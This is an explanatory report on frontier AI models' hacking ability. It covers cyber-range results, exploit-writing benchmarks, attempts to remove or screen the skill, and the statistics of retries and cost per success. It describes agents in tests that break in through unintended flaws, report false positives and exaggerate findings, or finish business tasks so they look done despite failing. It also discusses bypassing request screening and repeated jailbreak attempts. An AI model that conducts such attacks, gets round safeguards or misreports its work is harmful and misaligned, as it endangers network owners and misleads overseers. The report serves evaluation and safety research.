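AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly from a low base. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that in early 2023, models working unaided could complete cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour. Before April 2025, no model could do the institute's expert-level exercises, which typically require ten years' experience. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

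Those exercises test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, the institute built The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

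Later the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten. It was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, solving it in three attempts out of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%.

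An attempt was already cheap compared with skilled labour. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $46 but stalled partway through the attack. The institute cautions that a run could stall either because the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The second explanation would support the view that general unreliability holds attackers back.

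Zero Energy was a harder test of both. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also showed new behaviour in the institute's ranges, forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. These are general problem-solving skills, so one memorised trick can't explain the successful runs.

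The models' safeguards were off, though, and a setup error gave them a head start. Zero Energy, like the institute's earlier ranges, had no active defenders.

Irregular's tests give a more mixed picture of GPT-6 Astra. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and devices with no planted flaws, and the firm grouped the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be. Irregular compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

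| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short exercises: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short exercises: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short exercises: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

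GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results hardly varied between easy, medium and hard. Experts' expectations are evidently an unreliable guide to what is difficult for a model. This is a problem for the safety-case rule of testing the easiest routes to harm first, because a model could fail those tests and still succeed at something its testers had rated as harder.

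The difference between short exercises and real targets is just as large. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded at the short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, but it solved only 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, or 38%. OpenAI also reports a score of 100% on the ExploitBench test, but the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included some of the older ones. Either way, the perfect score overstates how often the model would succeed against up-to-date software.

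In hacking, the weaknesses include judgment as well as stealth. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes tests of Mythos Preview by XBOW, an offensive security firm. XBOW rated the model excellent at finding flaws in web applications but mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run, where its answers tended to be technically correct but wrong in practice. Its office work has drawn similar complaints, and in an attack this weakness could lead it to break the system the attacker wants to use.

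### The gap within one model

Three OpenAI models have results on both kinds of work. GPT-5.5's score on the institute's expert exercises comes from The Decoder, and the other figures come from the tests already described.

| Model | Ordinary work | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% of freelance projects | 71.4% on expert exercises; 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% of Epoch's criteria; every task needed revision or rejection | 38% of FrontierCyber; 11 of 11 completed runs on Zero Energy |
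| GPT-6.2 Astra | Below Epoch's standard for employees | 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy |

Subtracting one column from the other would be wrong. Epoch's 65% is a share of criteria met, while a run on a range either succeeds or fails. The Remote Labor Index covers hundreds of different projects, while each range is a single job that the model attempts several times. Epoch and the institute also select for difficulty, since Epoch drops tasks that models can do and the institute replaces ranges that models have solved.

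Taking task length into account gives a fairer comparison of GPT-5.5's abilities. Half of the freelance projects took a professional less than 11.5 hours, and GPT-5.5 satisfied the judges on about one project in sixteen. In three of ten attempts, it also completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The attack result comes from only ten runs of one range, but together with the expert exercises it suggests that GPT-5.5 was much closer to professional standard as a hacker than as a freelancer.

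An agent can be much better at one skill than at another that looks closely related. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, biology, chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet they describe it as bad at software engineering. A person who could break into a hardened network would usually be a decent programmer too, but an employer who judged GPT-6.2 Astra by its software projects would underestimate its ability as an intruder.

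In one important case, the dangerous skill has become reliable. Once GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off has a foothold in a company network that nobody is actively defending, it can be expected to take over the network. It succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its true success rate at no lower than about 78% with 95% confidence, and a typical run costs less than $200. Low reliability offers no protection in this case. It may still offer some where an attacker has to avoid detection or break into fully hardened software, since GPT-6 Astra evaded detection only about half the time and solved none of Irregular's elite challenges.

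Ordinary users might not notice when a skill reaches this level. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Claude Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who asked the two models only for emails and recipes would have little reason to think one was stronger.

### Does one general ability explain the scores?

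However, Epoch AI has found that a single general factor explains much of the variation in models' benchmark scores, so a model that beats its rivals on one test tends to beat them on others. If every skill reflects the same underlying ability, that would seem to rule out an agent that is poor at office work but excellent at hacking.

It can, because the general factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between one model's skills. Suppose three invented models have these success rates:

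| Model | Office work | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 70% |
| C | 15% | 90% |

The two columns are perfectly correlated. Every five-point gain in office work comes with a 20-point gain in hacking, so one general factor accounts for all the differences between the models. But every model is far better at hacking than at office work, and the gap grows from 45 points for A to 75 points for C.

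The arithmetic of correlation explains why. It starts by subtracting the average for each test, which is 10% for office work and 70% for hacking. This removes the 60-point difference between the averages before the comparison begins. A simple model of the scores shows the same thing:

score = *a* + *b* × *g* + error

In this formula, *g* is the model's general ability, *b* is how strongly the test score depends on *g*, and *a* is the score a model would get if *g* were zero. A general factor can explain nearly all the variation between models even if *a* and *b* are much higher for hacking than for office work.

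Real models seem to share many of their strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, such as memory, planning and communication. It found that performance varied more between abilities than between model families. A weakness they all share would barely affect a ranking of models but would be obvious in a comparison with people.

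Abilities also do not all improve with the general factor. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average score on Irregular's tests rose by 32 points for long attack scenarios but by only one point for evasion. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports the model's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but three points higher for software engineering.

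The general factor partly supports the first view. A model that is weak compared with other models is unlikely to be outstanding at hacking, so its rank on a broad index is useful evidence about its danger. Its success rate at office work is much poorer evidence, because the current models that are best at hacking also fail at office work.

Even a broad index can fail to show a sudden change in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch's index, only four points below GPT-6 Astra, but it never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. Compounding errors may partly explain the gap, because a small gain in accuracy at each step can make a long attack far more likely to succeed.

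## Why are agents good at writing exploits?

Writing an exploit is mostly reading and experimenting. Someone reads a program's code, guesses where it might mishandle an input, and runs the program to check. The guess is usually wrong or only partly right, but the result suggests a better one. An attacker needs to both find a vulnerability and develop an exploit that uses it, which Epoch AI treats as separate abilities.

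In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's Mythos Preview working through the same cycle. It reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, runs the program to check whether the flaw is real, and repeats this until it can report a flaw or stops. They call exploit writing "mostly mechanical" because it combines building blocks that specialists already understand. Mythos Preview used known techniques to exploit the new flaws it found, as most human attackers do.

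### What suits the work to a language model

A computer can check whether an exploit works. If the exploit is supposed to read a protected file, a tester can put a random string in the file and see whether the agent returns it. This allows developers to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. People could not mark that many attempts by hand. Software can also confirm many of the flaws that exploits use, since standard tools detect errors in how a program handles memory. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

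Automatic checks can give partial marks too. The ExploitBench test uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It has 16 markers of progress towards full control, so it can show which unfinished attempts came closer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the checking software replays each exploit under several random arrangements of memory, so an answer copied from one run doesn't count. These checks can still miss how the agent succeeded. On ExploitGym, another test, an AI judge has to catch agents that get in through a different flaw from the one they were given. This sometimes happens, and either flaw would be useful to a criminal.

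Nearly everything the agent handles is text, including the code, the commands it types and the error messages that come back. Programmers have also published enormous amounts of code for models to learn from, along with reports of what went wrong in it and the changes that fixed it. ExploitGym draws 869 real vulnerabilities from such sources, each with the faulty code and an input that triggers the fault. Memorisation can't fully explain the models' results, because Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had reported before. Models seem to have learned the kinds of mistakes that programmers make.

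Feedback is also fast, which gives an agent many chances to catch its mistakes. If each test takes ten seconds, an agent can run up to 720 of them in two hours, though time spent thinking will reduce that number.

Judging what a client wants has none of these advantages. Suppose a client asks for a brochure that feels "more premium". No program can score the result. What the client means may depend on a rival's brochure and on the taste of a director the agent never talks to, and nobody has written this down. The client replies days later, and if the reply is "not quite", the agent can't tell which of its many choices was wrong.

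METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, fit this explanation. METR found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of objective feedback. It did much better than earlier Claude models in a contest based on making AI training faster, but it fell short of experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument. Anthropic's staff found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and failed to verify important claims. Those habits do less damage in exploit work, where running the program again exposes a wrong guess.

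It is hard to say how much each cause contributes, because they usually occur together. Ordinary programming also offers text, examples, automatic checks and quick feedback, so hacking may not be a separate skill from programming.

### Did developers train for it?

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. The change was abrupt. In an experiment with Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

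This is a company's account of its own training, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training. A model trained on the public internet is exposed to a good deal of material about computer security, even if no one gives it security exercises. Training on ordinary debugging also reinforces many of the habits needed to write exploits.

Trends across the industry are consistent with Anthropic's account. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every four to five months before Mythos Preview. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. These similar growth rates could mean that hacking ability follows from coding ability, or that developers were training for both.

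Two later models allow a better comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, explains that the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. The system cards give these results, all with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
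| Open-source software: complete exploits, about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: working exploits, 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Opus 4.8 wrote 22 working Firefox exploits and Opus 5 wrote 131, though neither model was deliberately trained for cyber tasks. This is the best evidence that much of the skill at writing exploits comes with general ability.

The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that exploit writing depends on more than general ability. The two models score almost the same on Anthropic's general capability index, at 160.7 and 159.5, and find flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5 turns far more of those flaws into exploits. Cyber training for Mythos 5 would explain the gap, but so might some other difference between the models. A reasonable reading is that general ability now accounts for most of the skill at finding flaws and a large part of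 the skill at exploiting them, and that something more specific accounts for the rest.

The models' results also depend on where they start. The Firefox test gives them known crashes to work from and leaves out some of the browser's defences. In the open-source test, they must find a flaw themselves in fully patched software, and even Mythos 5.1 gets a complete exploit on only about 2% of targets.

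Some of the improvement may come from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models with better scaffolding improved on complex but well-defined tasks, including exploit construction, and on private challenges where success had been close to zero.

Sources also disagree about how sudden the advance was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the performance of models such as Mythos does not reflect a sudden jump in capability. Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. Both could be right, since small gains at each step of an exploit compound into a large gain over the whole exploit.

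### Will the unevenness last?

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to think that AI's abilities may stay uneven.

- **Checking.** Reinforcement learning works well where developers can define a good reward, as in mathematics and code. Business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong, and even choosing a child's summer camps is hard to score.
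- **Context.** A user can paste a codebase into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants, and has to deal with awkward web portals, out-of-date guidance and officials whose help depends on a good relationship.
- **Adversaries.** A scientist using AI for research has nobody trying to make it fail. A company that exposes an agent to the open web, or an army that uses one against an enemy, does.
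- **Physical work.** Some jobs that look purely mental depend on being there. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for experiments and has to work out by hand why they don't fit.

Exploit writing is at the favourable end of all four, at least while the agent works on its own copy of a program. When it attacks a live network with alert defenders, it also faces an adversary, which may be partly why GPT-6 Astra was so much weaker at evading detection than at finding and exploiting flaws.

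Toner also describes arguments that the unevenness will shrink. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then use that research to fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner thinks they might be right, and accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. But she is concerned with the order in which abilities arrive, because a lot can happen before the last ones do.

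There is some evidence that skill at coding can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Anthropic describes a task in which Opus 5 had to reconstruct a machine part from a drawing it could not view directly. It wrote its own computer-vision program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, and succeeded repeatedly. This approach probably helps less with problems that are hard to turn into code, such as working out what a client wants but hasn't said.

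The argument that automated research will remove these weaknesses has a similar problem. METR suspects that much AI research gets sparser and more expensive feedback than tests usually provide, and so depends on foresight and judgment. It found that Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level in both. If METR is right about the research, automating it requires the skills that models are slowest to acquire.

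Neither forecast is much reason to worry less about hacking. If the gap closes, it will probably be because agents have become better at ordinary work while remaining just as good at hacking.

### Can developers remove the skill?

If the ability to hack comes with the ability to code, a developer who wants to remove it may have to give up some of the coding ability that customers pay for. To repair a vulnerability, a programmer has to recognise it and understand how an attacker could use it. An agent without that knowledge would also be more likely to write unsafe code.

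When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities relative to its other abilities. The model still improved at advanced software engineering, and its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, The Decoder reports. It scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the two models' cyber skills to be similar.

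The model still became more useful, but the attempt removed little of its hacking skill. The effect may be larger than it appears from the scores, because a model that improves at coding would normally improve at hacking too. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment.

Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is useful to defenders, but much worse at turning them into exploits. Avoiding cyber training may therefore preserve more of the defensive skill than the offensive one, but it doesn't eliminate the offensive skill. Opus 5 still writes a working exploit in 52% of attempts on the Firefox test. The AI Security Institute tested an early version and found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks, despite being worse at writing exploits, and completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts.

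Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use "unlearning", further training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) assess both in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They consider careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from models that anyone can download. They say researchers still need to develop reliable unlearning.

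Their priorities for biological and chemical weapons include shared data filters and unlearning that resists tampering, but for cyber misuse they include neither and focus on harder tests, faster repair of vulnerabilities and monitoring of agents in use. That division makes sense if dangerous biology is easier to separate from useful knowledge than hacking is from programming. Filtering out discussions of exploits would still leave a model with the code and the ability to experiment on it.

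Exploit writing should be easy to relearn for the same reasons it is easy to learn. Someone who downloads a capable coding model can train it on exercises that can be checked automatically, and public test sets contain hundreds of real vulnerabilities to use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend that developers themselves retrain open models for harmful uses, to find out what others could do with them.

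Anthropic leaves the ability to write exploits in its strongest models and tries to block its use. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version of Mythos 5.1, with added software that screens requests and usually passes the ones it flags to the weaker Opus 4.8. This lowers Fable 5.1's performance on Anthropic's cyber tests to nearly the level of Opus 4.8. The screening also blocks some legitimate defensive work, though less than it did for Fable 5. Anthropic considers the screening extremely difficult but not impossible to bypass, and anyone who bypassed it would have access to a model that wrote working exploits in 98% of its attempts on the Firefox test.

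## How much can an agent do with a low success rate?

Claude Mythos 5.1 produced complete exploits for only about 2% of the targets in Anthropic's open-source test. Although an employer wouldn't accept that success rate from an employee, it might be enough for an attacker, who can often try again and may need only one success.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

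pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Its chance of succeeding every time is:

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. The 97% figure matters to an attacker who can keep trying until something works, while the 3% figure matters to a shop that uses the agent to process refunds, because each failure affects a customer even if the other refunds go well.

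Researchers first used pass@k for programming tasks, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of many. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because customer service needs consistency. In its tests, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was about 25%.

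With one attempt, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only this figure, often from a single run.

### The price of a success

An attacker who can retry needs enough money to keep going. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends that evaluators report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate:

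expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

This equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Irregular gives figures for a leading model on two of its hacking challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
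| Moving between computers on a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | about $965 |

In the first challenge, each attempt costs $3.81 and 1.7% of attempts succeed, so the average cost per success is about $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford to keep trying until they succeed.

These are averages, so an attacker may pay much more or less. If runs of the first challenge are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 41 runs, which cost about $156. About 36% of attackers would still have no success after spending $224, and a 95% chance of success takes about 175 runs, or $667.

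The estimates are also rough when successes are rare. For example, one success in 24 runs gives a rate of about 4.2%, close to the rate for the second challenge, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the expected cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

An attacker may also be able to run the agent more cheaply than the evaluator did. Successful runs of the second challenge cost only $7.15, because a run stops when it succeeds, while failed runs tend to use all 1,000 allowed steps. An attacker who stopped every run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, provided no successful run needed more than that. Some tasks take many steps however often the agent tries, so too low a limit would stop runs that would otherwise succeed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), the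 chance of at least one success in *k* attempts of at most *T* steps each.

An agent that rarely succeeds at a cheap task can cost less per success than one that always succeeds at an expensive task. GPT-6 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429. That is nearly twice the expected cost of one success in Irregular's first challenge at a 1.7% success rate, though control of a whole network is also worth much more to an attacker.

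If an agent has never solved a task, evaluators can't calculate its cost per success. Irregular asks them to report how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 is much better evidence of inability than failure after $2. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. At 3% and $3.81 a run, a success would cost about $130 on average.

Retries help only if chance decides whether a run succeeds. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes tests of three leading models from 2025 on ten challenges based on real security flaws. In one, a website left a folder named "uploads" open to the public. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and they found the folder only when the list happened to include that word. On this challenge and two others, models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. A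 run costs about $2 and four or five are likely to be enough, so the researchers count such challenges as solved. Five runs give an 83% to 99% chance of at least one success, by the formula for pass@k.

In another challenge, the agents had to look for leaked passwords in the public history of a company's code. They never looked there, so every run failed, and more runs of the same kind would probably have failed too.

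The agents also did worse with less direction. When they had a whole domain to search instead of a single website, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still no more than $10.

Expected cost per success is most useful for attackers with limited money who can go after many systems and lose little from a failed attempt. It matters less where a failure alerts the defenders or closes the way in. Wiz Research and Irregular add that the figure leaves out the cost of building an agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to supervise it.

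### Retrying one step at a time

The argument from compounding errors depends on one mistake ruining the whole attempt. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. The probability that it completes all ten without a mistake is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

An attacker who starts again after every mistake needs 1,024 runs on average. Most runs end early, after about two steps, so this comes to 2,046 attempts at individual steps. For *n* steps, the general formula is:

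average step attempts = (1/*p*ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *p*)

If the agent can instead keep its progress and retry only the step that failed, each step takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Here that means two attempts per step and 20 for the whole attack. Saving progress even once, after the fifth step, makes a large difference, and the attack then takes 124 attempts on average.

Retrying a failed step instead of restarting the whole attack saves less work when the agent is more reliable. In a 50-step attack with 95% accuracy at each step, restarting after each failure takes about 240 step attempts on average, while retrying takes about 53.

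This calculation holds only if the agent can tell whether a step worked and a failed step doesn't undo earlier progress. Writing an exploit on a private copy of a program usually meets both conditions, since running the program shows whether the exploit works and the agent can restart it after a crash. Exploring somebody else's network is less likely to meet them. In the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, a hidden piece of text proved that the agent had broken in. The researchers found that without such a clear signal, agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings.

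In office work, agents often meet neither condition. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. They examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 of the models. In 81% of these, the agent had changed something in the company's records and ended the job cleanly, so the work looked finished. In 43%, it had made unwanted changes. The researchers reset the records before each new attempt, but at a real company the next attempt would start from the damaged records.

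In the most common kind of failure, the agent did not recover from an error message, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Li and colleagues gave this label to 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, but they used it whenever it applied, even if something else had also gone wrong.

Agreement between several attempts can sometimes replace a direct check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would have essentially no chance of completing them all without an error.

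Their system asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and showed it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability:

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

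At 99.9% accuracy per move, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. The system would then get every move right in about 99.9% of attempts. The real system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake on the same step. One move in the experiment took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced repeated mistakes by throwing away answers that were very long or badly formatted.

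The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers knew the steps in advance and gave the model the strategy. An attacker exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't know the steps in advance. Several copies of a model may also agree on a command that the target then rejects, because their votes reflect what the model expects rather than how the network is set up. Still, the experiment shows that a long task can be completed with few errors even when the model's own error rate isn't low.

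### What an average hides

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply to a single task, but testers usually report an average over many tasks. If an agent breaks into 10% of targets on the first try, it might have a 10% chance against every target, or it might always break into one target in ten and never into the rest.

| | Every target falls one time in ten | One target in ten always falls |
|---|---|---|
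| Average success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Targets that fall at least once in 20 tries | 88% | 10% |
| Targets that fall 20 times out of 20 | practically none | 10% |

In the first case, a tester who sees a 10% success rate and concludes that most targets are safe would be badly wrong. In the second, putting that 10% into the formula for pass@k would give a badly wrong prediction that 88% of targets will fall. The second case is still worse for the vulnerable tenth of targets, because the attacker needs only one attempt against each.

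For a given average success rate, differences between targets can only lower the share that the agent succeeds against at least once and raise the share that it succeeds against every time.

Real agents differ a great deal in how evenly they succeed. In the business tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had nearly the same average:

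| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 20 tries (pass@20) | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row (pass^20) | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks solved every time | 231 | 68 |

For about three-quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded either on every try or on none. If it had a 58.3% chance at every task, it would solve practically all of them at least once in 20 tries, and it would almost never solve a task 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 succeeded at far more tasks at least once but was dependable at far fewer.

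These were office tasks, but the same difference would matter in an attack. A criminal who can retry freely would prefer an agent like Kimi-K3. A criminal who can choose the target but gets only one attempt would prefer an agent like GPT-6 Astra, if practice runs could show which targets it always succeeds against. The average success rate would not help either of them choose between the agents.

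The 2% for Mythos 5.1 is also hard to interpret without knowing how the successes were spread across programs. If every attempt had the same 2% chance of breaking any program, 100 attempts at each would break about 87% of them. If the agent always broke the same few programs and never the others, extra attempts would achieve nothing.

### Research on repeated attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much weak models improve when they get many tries. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. At the time, the best result by any system with a single attempt was 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the cost.

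The models are old, but these experiments show two limits on retries that still apply. One is that a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. If every software problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 18 attempts would have solved over 95% of them. Instead, 250 attempts left 44% unsolved. One family of small models solved none of the problems from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

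The other limit is recognising a success. On mathematics problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of problems correctly at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. With no automatic way to tell which answers were right, Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and a second model that scored the answers. The best result from these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Extra attempts therefore help someone writing an exploit, who can run it to see whether it works, much more than someone who has to judge a long argument.

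Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the average rises so slowly. On each problem the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially, as the formula for pass@k implies. They confirmed this on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Across a whole set of problems, however, the average often follows a power law:

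−log(average pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

The cause is a group of problems with very low success rates, which remain unsolved long after the easier ones are solved. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for an average of 50%. After 20 attempts, about 4.8% of problems would still be unsolved. If every problem had exactly a 50% success rate, the figure would be about one in a million. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was an exception in the jailbreak tests, and it fits this explanation. It had no such group of very hard prompts, since every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts, and the average success rate against it rose faster than a power law.

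A developer who wants to know what thousands of attempts could achieve may be able to run only dozens. The usual estimate of pass@k requires at least *k* attempts at each problem, so it can't be used here. Many researchers have instead fitted a line to the results for small *k* and extended it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method because the points used to fit the line all come from the same data and vary in precision, and because the results may not follow a power law until *k* is large.

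Instead, they estimate how success rates vary across problems, using a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and calculate pass@k from that. They also make more attempts at the problems with the fewest successes, since those problems determine pass@k when *k* is large. Using 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts at every problem more accurately than earlier methods did.

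Kazdan and colleagues' calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. They note that this excludes agents that repair code in response to errors and attackers who adjust a jailbreak after each refusal. Such attackers could succeed more often than forecast because they learn from earlier attempts.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Rare behaviour can also appear when nobody is trying to produce it, because ordinary use involves a huge number of requests. If a model handles a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, it will produce one harmful response a day on average. A test of a few thousand requests would probably find none.

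Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such responses from small tests. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query would produce the behaviour being tested for if someone sent it again. A query can therefore provide information about risk even if the response was harmless.

The method converts each probability *p* into a score:

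*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

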